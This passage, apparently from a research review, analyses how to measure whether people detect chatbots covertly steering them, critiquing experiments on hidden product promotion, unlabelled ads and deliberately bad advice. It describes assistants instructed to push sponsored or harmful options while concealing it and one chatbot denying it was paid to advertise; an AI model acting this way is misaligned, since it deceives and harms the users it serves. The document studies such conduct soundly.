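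Here the formula gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. If 20% of people knew the answer and the other 80% guessed, a quarter of the guessers would be right by luck. That would add another 20%, for a total of 40% correct.

This formula is the correction for guessing from the table, with 1/k in place of the false-alarm rate, and it rests on the same all-or-nothing theory. Suppose every participant could rule out two of the trackers but couldn't tell which of the other two the assistant was pushing. Half of them would guess correctly, and the formula would give 33% as the share who knew the answer, even though nobody did.

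The formula also assumes that guessers spread their guesses evenly, which they seldom do. Researchers can measure how often people guess each option by asking the neutral arm the same question. If 35% of people there name the band, 35% is a better baseline than 25%, and the corrected figure falls from 20% to about 8%. Even this baseline is too low if people who bought the band name it because they bought it, since more people buy it in the steered arm.

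With two options, signal detection theory gives an alternative that doesn't assume people either know or guess. Suppose a participant reads two conversations, one steered and one neutral, and has to say which was steered. She picks the one that seems more suspicious, and

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ reverses z and turns a distance back into a proportion. The √2 appears because she compares two uncertain impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. A d′ of 0.32 corresponds to 59% correct, where a coin toss would get 50%. This is probably the easiest way to explain a d′ to somebody who has never met one.

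The relation applies only when one person compares a steered item with an unsteered one. A yes/no question about a single conversation also has two answers, but people can lean towards yes or no, so half of them being right doesn't mark chance in the same way. Wixted illustrates the problem with two people who judge old and new faces. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but one is right about 84% of the faces and the other about 74%, because the second says "old" far more readily.

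### Scores that combine noticing with identification

Some studies combine noticing and identification in a single number. People who report no bias score zero, and people who report bias are scored on how accurately they name what the assistant was pushing. The group's average is the share who noticed multiplied by the average accuracy among them. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of people noticed bias and their average accuracy was 80.1%, which multiply to the reported 17.9%.

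A composite score avoids giving credit for vague suspicion, but very different results can produce the same score. If 20% of people notice and 90% of them name the right tracker, the score is 18%. If 60% notice and 30% of them name it, the score is also 18%, although 30% is little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four trackers. A reader needs both percentages to tell these results apart.

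The score also depends on the criterion. Suppose 30% of people say yes to the plain question and 80% of them name the right tracker, for a score of 24%. A leading question gets another 30% to say yes, but they have no idea which tracker it was and guess. If a quarter of them guess right, the score rises to 31.5%. A concealed sales pitch could lower the score by leaving more people with a suspicion too faint for them to say yes, because those people score zero.

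Accuracy among people who said they noticed is also hard to compare between arms, because people select themselves into that group. If a warning makes more people say yes, the additional people are probably less certain than those who would have said yes anyway. Accuracy in the group could then fall even if the warning harmed nobody's judgement.

When people can name several products, the detection rate also depends on how researchers score their answers. If the score is the share of a person's named products that the assistant promoted, someone who names only one of three promoted products gets 100%. Someone who names all three and adds a wrong one gets 75%, despite identifying more. In a neutral arm, the assistant promotes nothing, so there is no right answer to score. Researchers could get a baseline by picking a random product for each neutral participant after the conversation and scoring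 the participant's answers as though the assistant had promoted that product. This would show how high people can score by naming whatever comes to mind.

### How often a suspicion is right

Experimenters usually put similar numbers of people in each arm. Suppose half the participants talk to a steering assistant, and 30% of them suspect steering, compared with 20% of the other half. Then 60% of those who suspect steering are right. Steering may be much rarer outside the laboratory, though nobody knows how common it is. If 5% of conversations were steered, or 50 in every 1,000, the same rates would mean that people correctly suspect 15 of those 50 and wrongly suspect 190 of the other 950. About 7% of their suspicions (15 of 205) would be right.

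Medical statisticians call this proportion the *positive predictive value*. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, define it as the share of patients with positive test results who are correctly diagnosed. They point out that a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how common the disease is. Here, it depends on how common the steering is.

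More suspicious people would not do much better. At the rates from the leading question, they would catch 30 of the 50 steered conversations but also accuse 456 honest ones, so only about 6% of their suspicions would be right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6% for half of all suspicions to be right, assuming people still caught 30% of the steered conversations. The same arithmetic applies to software that scans conversations for steering.

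A wrong suspicion may do a user little harm if she only checks the price elsewhere, but it does more harm if she ignores good advice about her health. The calculation also assumes that the rates from the experiment apply outside it, and they may not. People in a paid study may expect a trick, while people using a shop's chatbot may have better reasons to suspect it than participants who have never heard of the company.

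### Small groups and differences that fail to appear

The invented rates above have no margin of error. If each arm has 40 people, a 30% hit rate is 12 people. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for proportions, is about 18% to 45% for the hit rate and about 10% to 35% for the false-alarm rate. The interval for d′ is roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so people may be quite good at telling the assistants apart or unable to do so. With 400 people in each arm, the interval for d′ narrows to between 0.1 and 0.5.

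Identification rates are usually even less certain, because they are calculated only from the people who noticed. If 9 of those 12 name the right tracker, the rate is 75%, but the interval runs from 47% to 91%. Even if none of the 40 people in the neutral arm complains, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) is a good model for reporting detection results. It measured how well people distinguished AI teammates from human ones, and its methods include intervals for the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′. It also let people answer "not sure". Studies of steering could offer the same option, as long as they state whether "not sure" counts as a no.

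With 40 people in each arm, the difference between 30% and 20% isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −9 to 29 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no detection and with a great deal of it. They don't show that steered participants were no more suspicious than the others, or that the steering was undetectable.

Research on unconscious learning shows how widespread this mistake can be. In a common experiment, people search for a letter T among many Ls. They get faster at finding it in repeated arrangements, and then take a test of whether they recognise those arrangements. If the group doesn't do significantly better than chance on the test, researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 181 such analyses and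 found that 78.5% were non-significant. Yet when they pooled the results that reported enough detail, people recognised the arrangements more often than chance, even after they removed every result that was significant by itself. Most of the tests were too small to detect this reliably. According to *Regressive research*, their average power was about 0.2, meaning that a typical test had about a one-in-five chance of finding awareness when it existed.

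A group test can also miss a minority of people who are aware. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* showed in simulations that common tests often classify a whole sample as unaware when a small proportion of people perform slightly above chance. In a study of steering, those few people might be the ones who noticed it.

To argue that detection is absent, or too rare to matter, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure. Researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, ideally before collecting data. Suppose they choose 10 percentage points. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of +10 points or more and one to reject a difference of −10 points or more. If both tests succeed, they can treat the arms as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence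 interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. In the study with 40 people per arm, that interval runs from about −6 to 26, so the result is undetermined.

Equivalence tests need many people. By Lakens's formula, if the true rate of yes answers is 20% in both arms, researchers need about 275 people per arm for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 percentage points. Halving the bound to 5 points roughly quadruples that number. When researchers have no better way to choose a bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is workable, but what counts as negligible then depends on how many people the researchers can afford to recruit. For covert steering, a better bound would be based on how many customers would have to notice before a shop stopped doing it, but nobody has a good estimate of that number.

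Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the question the researchers asked. If participants take "biased" to mean politically biased, both arms may answer no at the same rate, although many people in one arm know which tracker the shop wanted to sell.

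## Shopping and advertising experiments

Shopping suits research on hidden objectives because guesses about a product are easy to mark right or wrong and companies have an obvious motive to steer people. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, though the company had said the ads would not alter the chatbot's replies. In the experiments below, chatbots instead promote products within their replies.

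*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. The researchers knew of no earlier study of how language models might influence consumer preferences. They instructed GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, to ask shoppers about their preferences and subtly steer them towards one of the products. Talking to this assistant significantly changed what people chose. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept, and expect that companies with money and customer data could build something more effective. They designed the assistant to avoid detection, but that doesn't show how many shoppers noticed the steering. Measuring detection requires a question, a scoring rule and a comparison group, and a later experiment by Salvi and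 colleagues shows how much the result depends on all three.

### Five ways to sell an e-book

Salvi and colleagues wanted their experiment to be closer to a real shop than the simple choices in earlier work. In January and February 2026 they recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each person picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, assembled from two Goodreads lists of readers' favourites. The books cost between $3 and $10, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. After collecting the data, the researchers discovered they couldn't deliver e-books, so they paid each participant the book's price in cash instead. Three-quarters of the participants used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, so unfamiliarity with chatbots probably doesn't explain what they missed.

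When a shopper asked for, say, a novel set in the Second World War, the software fetched the closest matches and made a random fifth of them sponsored. Shoppers whom nothing influenced would therefore end up with a sponsored book about 20% of the time. There were five arms:

- **Search placement.** Shoppers used an ordinary search engine that showed ten books to a page, with the two sponsored ones at the top.
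- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed five books in a row that shoppers could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but every book had only its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Persuasion.** The chatbot wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to push the sponsored one strongly and never admit to doing so.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned shoppers in advance that it would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
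- **Subtle persuasion.** The chatbot had to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping its descriptions of all five books to a similar length.

Each arm had about 400 people. In the four chat arms, the researchers also randomly assigned each shopper to one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

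The first three arms ran as one study in January, and the labelled and subtle arms ran as another in February. Comparing the subtle arm with the ordinary persuasion arm therefore means comparing people who signed up a few weeks apart. This probably matters little, because both groups came from the same website and met the same criteria, but the comparison is slightly weaker evidence than one within either study.

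The main results were as follows (all figures are percentages):

| | Search placement | Chat placement | Persuasion | Labelled persuasion | Subtle persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4 | 26.8 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 40.7 |
| Reported bias | 11.7 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 39.9 | 14.6 |
| Accuracy in naming sponsored books, among those who reported bias | 24.4 | 37.6 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 68.0 |
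| Detection accuracy (people who reported no bias score zero) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 35.1 | 9.5 |
| Kept the book, before debriefing | 33.1 | 30.3 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| Kept the book, after debriefing | 31.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 33.8 | 33.0 |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect. In the search arm, the share of people who chose one was not significantly above the 20% expected by chance. Doing the same in a chatbot raised the share by only about 4 points, which could also have been chance. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. The five models were about equally persuasive, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

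The label and warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a reduction, but this one wasn't statistically significant. The interval for the difference runs from about 15 points lower to 4 points higher, so the warning may have done nothing or deterred as many as a quarter of the people who would otherwise have chosen a sponsored book. It clearly didn't cancel the effect of the sales pitch, since more than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book, twice as many as in the chat-placement arm, where shoppers got no warning.

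### How many shoppers noticed

In the persuasion arm, 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book and 22% said they had noticed any bias. The steering evidently influenced many more people than it alerted. Some of the 22% may have been false alarms, but the experiment can't show how many because every arm promoted something.

The two placement arms are the nearest substitute for an arm with no promotion. About 11% of people in them reported bias. In the search arm, 24% of the books these people named were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected if they had named books at random. Most of them had therefore noticed something other than the paid placement, perhaps that the search engine ranked bestsellers highly. In the chat-placement arm the figure was 38%, which might mean that a few people spotted the pattern. But it comes from only 43 people, its interval runs from 23% to 52%, and the first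 book in a row is probably the easiest to remember. With no promotion, probably a little under 11% of people would have reported bias.

Against this baseline, open persuasion led about 11 or 12 more shoppers in every 100 to report bias. Treating the chat-placement arm as if it were neutral gives low d′ values of about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for subtle persuasion.

The chatbot's instructions also weaken the comparison. In the chat-placement arm, the researchers told the model not to write descriptions, while in the persuasion arms it wrote something about every book. An assistant that offers opinions may attract more complaints of bias than one that just displays a catalogue, even if its opinions are honest, so some of the additional complaints may have been about the chatbot's tone. A better comparison group would have talked to a chatbot that described all five books with equal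 enthusiasm.

Most people who complained in the persuasion arm knew which books the chatbot was promoting. Their accuracy was 80.1%, four times what random naming would give. Some may have just named the book they had chosen, but if everyone had done that, accuracy would have been about 61%, the share who chose a sponsored book (assuming that people who noticed were as likely as anyone else to choose one). The evidence is stronger in the subtle arm, where accuracy was 68.0% and naming one's own choice would have given about 41%. In the search arm, accuracy was only 2 points above the share who chose a sponsored book.

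Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that low detection scores mostly reflect a failure to notice bias, since people who noticed it could usually identify where it was. The results fit that conclusion, but the researchers showed the list only to people who had already said yes to a yes/no question, and that design is bound to produce something like this pattern. If they had shown everyone the list, accuracy would surely have been lower than 80%, but the share of people who could pick out a sponsored book might have been well above 17.9%.

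### Whether concealment worked

Instructions to be subtle lowered the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, which is not significantly higher than in either placement arm. This does not quite establish that the subtle chatbot aroused no more suspicion than a neutral-sounding one. The difference from the chat-placement arm was 4.0 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 0 to 8, so an equivalence test would succeed with a bound of 10 points but fail with a bound of 5.

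The combined score leads to a different conclusion from the yes/no question. Detection accuracy in the subtle arm was 9.5%, significantly higher than in both placement arms, because people who reported bias were much better at identifying the favoured books. Compared with chat placement, about 4 more people in every 100 reported bias, but the score was about 6 points higher. Even if all of these additional people had named the right book, they would account for only 4 of those points. The remaining difference could be chance. It could also mean that some people who would have reported bias in any chatbot now had a real bias to identify. If so, comparing only the yes answers would miss them, since they would answer yes in both arms.

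Salvi and colleagues describe the subtle chatbot's influence as nearly invisible. This is fair in absolute terms, since 40.7% of shoppers chose a sponsored book and most of them reported nothing. But the subtle chatbot was also much less persuasive than the open one, and a chatbot that pushes less should attract less notice. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion led about 34 more shoppers in every 100 to choose a sponsored book and about 12 more to report bias. Subtle persuasion led about 14 more to choose one and 4 more to report bias. Both amount to roughly one additional report for every three additional sponsored choices. The figures for the subtle chatbot are too uncertain to establish that the two ratios are equal, but they give little reason to think that its persuasion was harder to detect relative to its effect. It may have drawn fewer reports just because it pushed less.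 Researchers could test this by comparing a chatbot that hides its aim with an open one that is equally persuasive.

A company might still prefer the subtle version, since it produced twice as many sponsored choices as chance would and few complaints.

### What people knew but did not report

In the labelled arm, only 39.9% of people answered yes to the bias question, even though the researchers had told them about the promotion. If the question measured awareness of promotion, nearly all of them should have said yes, so this result is the best evidence that the bias question doesn't capture some of what people know.

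Some shoppers may have overlooked the labels or decided that open promotion isn't bias. Others may have treated "Sponsored" as a fact about the book, like its price, and still believed the chatbot's praise was sincere, roughly as Salvi and colleagues suggest. That would be a real misunderstanding, and it would help explain why the label had so little effect on choices.

A better label might help shoppers who misread the praise, but no label would protect those who understood it and bought the book anyway, and they may not have needed protection. Because the survey doesn't distinguish between these two groups, the 35.1% detection accuracy in this arm can't be used to estimate how many shoppers understood the praise.

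This also makes the figures from the other arms less certain. A shopper in the persuasion arm could have noticed the assistant pushing the thriller and still reported no bias, because a shop's assistant is expected to push books. Nobody knows how many did. But since 60% of people who were explicitly warned reported no bias, it would be rash to assume that the 78% who reported none in the persuasion arm all failed to notice anything.

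Among participants in the labelled arm who reported bias, accuracy was 87.3%. This is further below 100% than one might expect, since the labels were visible during the session. Some participants had probably forgotten which books were labelled by the time they took the survey, and others may have meant a different bias.

### Whether they kept the book

After the shopping task, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each arm, with no significant differences between arms. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, reasoning that those who had merely gone along with a sales pitch would readily take the cash. Shoppers in all five arms were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

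This result is less surprising than it sounds because the sponsored books were, on average, no worse than the rest. A shopper whom the chatbot steered from one well-liked novel to another lost very little. The result might not hold for Nora's fitness tracker, because the shop was promoting a product that suited her badly. The intervals are also fairly wide. The share who kept the book in the persuasion arm could have been from about 5 points lower than in the search arm to 14 points higher.

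The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet around two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Many of these shoppers can't have cared much which book they got. People are presumably easier to steer when they have no strong preference, and they have less reason to be on their guard. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which ruled out the most obvious way to check a recommendation. For both reasons, 61.2% may be higher than the same chatbot would achieve with an expensive purchase.

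The researchers then revealed that they had been studying promotion, told participants which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion arms, 3.2 points in the chat-placement arm and 1.2 points in the search arm. Among participants who had first kept the book, 26 of about 152 (17%) switched to the cash in the persuasion arm, compared with 10 of about 133 (8%) in the search arm. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider, so the effect on people whom the chatbot had successfully steered may have been larger.

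Salvi and colleagues had predicted no change. They attribute the drop to reactance, the urge to push back when people feel someone is trying to control their choice, and suggest that trust built up in conversation may be especially fragile. The comparison between the persuasion and search arms supports some effect of this kind. The chat-placement arm adds little evidence, because the difference between drops of 3.2 and 1.2 points could easily be chance.

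The most puzzling figure is the 5.0-point drop in the labelled arm, where the debriefing should have told shoppers nothing new. The researchers think these shoppers may not have taken in the warning, or may not have realised that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. But the debriefing also framed the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and some participants may have given up the book because that seemed the appropriate response to learning they had been manipulated. A debriefing that gave the same facts but called the promotion ordinary advertising would help separate these explanations. In every arm, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the debriefing.

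### Advertisements where nobody expects them

Participants in the e-book experiment knew they were choosing a product, but someone who asks a chatbot for a meal plan or a cover letter has less reason to expect a sales pitch. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this situation with 179 people, telling them the study was about a chatbot's personality. A journal published the work in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.

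The chatbot looked like ChatGPT and ran on one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. A third of participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, a third got replies containing unlabelled advertisements, and a third got the advertisements with a small blue "Sponsored" link under the reply. To produce the advertisements, the software sorted each request into a topic, picked a product at random from a list of ten for that topic, and built a profile of the user from the conversation. It then instructed the model to mention the product subtly and favourably, tailor the pitch to the user and include a link where possible. For example, a request for a diet and exercise routine might produce a plan that recommended a particular calorie-counting app.

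Participants completed three assigned tasks and one of their own, then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. Conversations contained nearly eight advertisements on average. Real services may advertise less often, which would annoy users less but might also make the advertisements harder to spot.

Tang and Shin write that half of the participants who received labelled advertisements didn't notice any advertising language in the replies. This figure comes from a question about whether participants had noticed or clicked on any "sponsored" buttons, which half of those in the labelled arms said they hadn't. It therefore doesn't measure how often people miss hidden advertising. A person could easily have missed a small blue link and still realised that the chatbot was pushing a brand, or seen the link and ignored it. The question also doesn't measure whether people who got unlabelled advertisements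 noticed anything, because there was no link for them to see.

In the preprint, 49% of people in the labelled arms missed the link. This is a useful but rough measure of how well the label worked, because those arms had fewer than 60 people and the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 62%. Tang and colleagues later said in a presentation of the study that 51.7% noticed the link. Only four people clicked it according to the preprint, and only two according to the presentation.

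For unlabelled advertising, the more relevant question was whether the chatbot had mentioned any products or brands and, if so, how participants felt about them. Depending on the arm, 67% to 88% of people who received advertisements noticed brands. This is weaker evidence of detection than noticing bias, because an ordinary chatbot also mentions brands. Tang and colleagues report that fewer people recognised these mentions as advertising. They cite the 67% of all participants who said they trusted the chatbot, but that figure includes people who saw no advertisements, and a person can trust a chatbot that she knows is advertising.

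The written answers are better evidence. One participant noticed the chatbot mentioning Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed it named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another thought it was summarising search results, which also favour well-known products. Some people treated the advertisers' links as references and found the chatbot more credible because it seemed to cite sources. These participants saw the advertising but had a reasonable, innocent explanation for it. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the mention never changed its meaning. Paying more attention would not have helped them much, since they had already noticed the products or links.

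Ratings of the chatbot support the same conclusion. With GPT-4o, participants rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more helpful and credible than the version with none. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one, which suggests that the label made at least some people warier. GPT-3.5 advertised more clumsily and drew more complaints. Participants also rated the chatbot's neutrality, which could have served as a measure of suspicion, but their answers to the three statements behind this score weren't consistent enough with each other. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.42, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

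The survey also seems to have created some of the suspicion it recorded. According to Tang and colleagues, participants mostly began to see the advertisements negatively after reaching the survey questions about products and advertising. Before rating the statement that the chatbot was advertising to them, they answered one question about brands and another about sponsored buttons, so a high rating would be hard to interpret.

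The chat logs don't have this problem, because participants wrote their messages before they saw any questions. Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising. One wrote "are you advertising products to me?" and another asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it had mentioned three times. Others told it to take a product out of their text, which shows annoyance but not necessarily a suspicion that anyone was paying for the mention. If all 18 were among the 120 or so people who received advertisements, that would be about 15%. This is a minimum, because people could have noticed the advertising without mentioning it.

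Asking the chatbot was a poor way to check for advertising. One participant asked it early on whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. The participant later complained that it had lied. Someone who notices the steering, correctly guesses the reason and asks about it may drop the suspicion when the chatbot denies it, and a questionnaire at the end would then record that person as having noticed nothing.

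Tang and colleagues also asked all participants whether they thought they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise to them. About 35% said yes, about 35% said no, and the rest said it would depend. These answers measure confidence and can't be scored as right or wrong, but they are useful because people who think they would notice have less reason to check.

### How well people recognise advertising without a chatbot

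A low recognition rate for chatbot advertising would be less remarkable if people also often failed to recognise other advertising that blends into its surroundings. The usual comparison is with *native advertising*, such as a sponsored article that looks like a news story. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran two experiments in which people read online articles that were advertisements, with disclosure labels that varied in wording and position. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports that only 17 of 242 people (7%) in the first experiment identified the article as advertising. In the second, which tracked readers' eye movements, 17% did.

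In another study, 32% of participants failed to recognise any of the seven native advertisements they encountered, according to the University of Florida's *Media Industry and Consumers*. The other 68% recognised at least one. That share is much higher than 7% or 17%, but it is about what we would expect if each advertisement had a 15% chance of being spotted, independently of the others. The same ability to recognise advertising can therefore look poor or respectable depending on whether researchers count advertisements or people. This distinction also matters for chatbots, because a person who talks to one every day has many chances to notice that it keeps recommending the same brand.

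By these standards, shoppers in the e-book experiment did not do unusually badly. In the labelled arm, 39.9% reported bias, and about half of the people in the labelled arms of the chatbot experiment saw the "Sponsored" link. Both figures are well above 7%, but the questions were different. To recognise an article as an advertisement, readers had to classify it correctly, whereas the e-book shoppers only had to say yes to a question that mentioned bias, and the chatbot users only had to remember a link that the question described.

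The comparison also leaves out an important difference. A sponsored article is separate from the text around it, so a reader who notices the label knows which text to distrust. When a chatbot works a brand into a meal plan, the same sentence can be both advertisement and advice. In the e-book experiment, part of the selling consisted of lukewarm descriptions of the other books, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't draw attention to those descriptions.

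## Experiments with assistants that give bad advice on purpose

The e-book shoppers had little to lose, because the sponsored novels were on average as good as the rest. Other researchers have told an assistant to recommend something that would leave the user worse off, or to get personal details out of them. Noticing the hidden objective matters more in these cases, and it should also be easier, because bad advice is a clue. If an assistant keeps praising a tracker that plainly doesn't suit Nora, for example, she may wonder why.

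### Six decisions with a wrong answer

Sabour and colleagues released their trial as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, under the new title *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. About half of the 233 participants considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and a website for buying clothes. The other half considered three emotional problems: a poor self-image, a quarrel with a close friend and a boss who criticised everything. Each scenario had one good option and three bad ones. In the quarrel, for example, the good option was to talk to the friend and hear their side, and the bad ones were to withdraw from the friendship, vent the anger or take the blame.

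The researchers chose one bad option in each scenario as the assistant's target. In the quarrel scenario, this was venting. In the tracker scenario, it was a $130 pre-order-only model with no reviews, which might never arrive. The good option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews averaging 4.7 out of 5. Both fit the buyer's $150 budget. Participants could read these details before they talked to the assistant.

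All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective, and one had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics. The two with the hidden objective had instructions to be subtle by discussing every option in a balanced way, appearing neutral, and settling for a different bad option if the user resisted. Replies were limited to two sentences, which left little room for excessive enthusiasm that might alert the user. All three assistants also received the participant's results from a short personality test.

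According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the PNAS version, both steering assistants multiplied the odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight. The share of people who preferred a bad option rose by up to 38 percentage points in the purchase scenarios and up to 20 points in the emotional ones.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by five multiplies the chance by less than five. If 30% of people prefer a bad option, the odds are 30 to 70, and five times those odds corresponds to about 68%. The newspaper The Standard reported in *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) that people chose badly five to eight times more often, which would be impossible if 30% chose badly to begin with, since five times 30% is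 more than 100%.

The preprint gives conflicting figures for how often people in the neutral arm moved to a harmful option in purchase decisions, with 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section. By either figure, many people changed their minds for the worse after talking to an assistant with no hidden objective, so a bad choice is poor evidence that the assistant steered them.

The preprint also gives average ratings on a ten-point scale. In the purchase scenarios, the target's rating rose by 0.2 points after a conversation with the neutral assistant, by 1.5 with the assistant that had a hidden objective, and by 1.7 with the one that also had a list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, it fell by 0.3 points with the neutral assistant, rose by 1.4 with the hidden objective alone, and rose by 0.6 when the tactics were added. The tactics therefore didn't reliably increase the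 assistant's influence.

### Helpful assistants with a hidden objective

The table shows how the researchers classified participants' written answers about the assistant. The counts follow from the percentages and the size of each group, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | People | Called the assistant helpful | Mentioned signs of manipulation | Interval for the mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
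| Purchases, neutral | 40 | 97.5% (39) | 0% (0) | 0–9% |
| Purchases, hidden objective | 38 | 86.8% (33) | 13.2% (5) | 6–27% |
| Purchases, objective and tactics | 38 | 78.9% (30) | 28.9% (11) | 17–45% |
| Emotional, neutral | 39 | 87.2% (34) | 2.6% (1) | 0–13% |
| Emotional, hidden objective | 37 | 86.5% (32) | 8.1% (3) | 3–21% |
| Emotional, objective and tactics | 41 | 75.6% (31) | 9.8% (4) | 4–23% |

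At least three-quarters of the people in every steered group called the assistant helpful. Nonalgorithmic asks what a health system learns when it finds that its clinicians are satisfied with an AI model. These results suggest that the health system learns little about whose interests the model serves, because people can rate an assistant that works against them nearly as highly as an honest one.

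The ratings are weaker evidence that participants were unaware of the manipulation. The preprint describes the rates of helpfulness as comparable with the neutral arm's, but in the purchase scenarios 8 of 38 people found the assistant with tactics unhelpful, compared with 1 of 40 for the neutral assistant, a statistically significant difference. Some people evidently reacted to the steering, although they may have thought the advice was poor without suspecting that the assistant was working against them.

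Finding an assistant unhelpful is also different from suspecting it of having a hidden objective. In the emotional scenarios, 5 of 39 people called the neutral assistant unhelpful, although it had no hidden objective. Almost the same proportion (5 of 37) said this of the assistant that had one.

Among the people who discussed purchases with the assistant that had only a hidden objective, five mentioned manipulation and five called the assistant unhelpful. These could be ten different people, or the same five, in which case the people who called the assistant unhelpful would be exactly those who were suspicious. The researchers have both answers from each participant, so they could find out by counting how many people gave each combination.

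An assistant with a hidden objective can also be helpful. This one had instructions to discuss every option, and someone who learned the difference between a subscription and a one-off price could sincerely call it useful. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary buyer, so bad advice cost them nothing. They might have judged the assistant more harshly if they had spent $130 of their own money with a company that had no reviews.

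The preprint's second argument for covertness is that participants rated the three assistants similarly for personalisation, soundness and informativeness. But with about 40 people in each group, these comparisons are imprecise. In the purchase scenarios, participants rated the assistant with tactics 0.9 points lower for soundness than the neutral one on the ten-point scale. The 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly zero to almost two points, so they may have thought its reasoning considerably worse than the neutral assistant's.

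### The 24 people who mentioned manipulation

The remarks about ulterior motives are better evidence, but there are few of them. The researchers classified the answers themselves, and the preprint reports no check on whether two readers would have agreed. Reclassifying one answer would change a group's rate by about 2.5 percentage points.

In the purchase scenarios, 11 people raised suspicions about the assistant that was given a list of manipulation tactics, compared with 5 for the assistant without one. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the list may have made the assistant more conspicuous without making it much more persuasive.

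In the purchase scenarios, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.2 for the assistant with only a hidden objective and 1.7 for the one that also used tactics. Both values are far higher than the 0.5 for the openly persuasive e-book chatbot, mainly because nobody in the neutral arm volunteered a suspicion. They include the usual adjustment for that zero and depend heavily on which adjustment is used.

The emotional scenarios need no adjustment, but their results are hardly more certain. d′ is about 0.55 without tactics and 0.65 with them, and both 95% intervals run from roughly −0.4 to 1.6. These estimates depend heavily on the one person in the neutral arm who mentioned manipulation; if a second person had, they would have dropped to 0.24 and 0.34. The data are compatible both with people being unable to tell which kind of assistant they were talking to and with their being quite good at it.

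Sabour and colleagues suggest that the influence was more covert in the emotional scenarios. Across the two steered groups combined, 16 of 76 people mentioned manipulation after discussing purchases and 7 of 78 after discussing emotional problems, a borderline difference. It may be real, since shoppers can check the assistant's claims against prices and review counts, whereas advice to let your anger out looks much like ordinary sympathy. The assistant also diverted attention from drawbacks or explained them away more often with purchases, and it tried to create pleasant feelings about the target in 46% of its replies about emotional problems, compared with 30% for purchases. But the assistants also shifted fewer preferences in the emotional scenarios, so fewer people may have noticed manipulation because there was less of it.

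The preprint doesn't report whether the people who noticed the manipulation were less influenced by it. Of the 24 who mentioned manipulation, 23 had talked to a steering assistant, and the researchers have each person's ratings of the options from before and after the conversation. If those 23 people's ratings moved towards the target as much as everyone else's, noticing did little to protect them or came too late. Even a rough comparison would be useful, though the sample is too small for a precise one.

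### Hidden aims that are good for the user

The steering assistants in that trial had aims that were both hidden and harmful, so a suspicious participant might have been reacting to the secrecy or to the harm. Shen and colleagues' PUPPET study (March 2026) can separate the two. It recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges.

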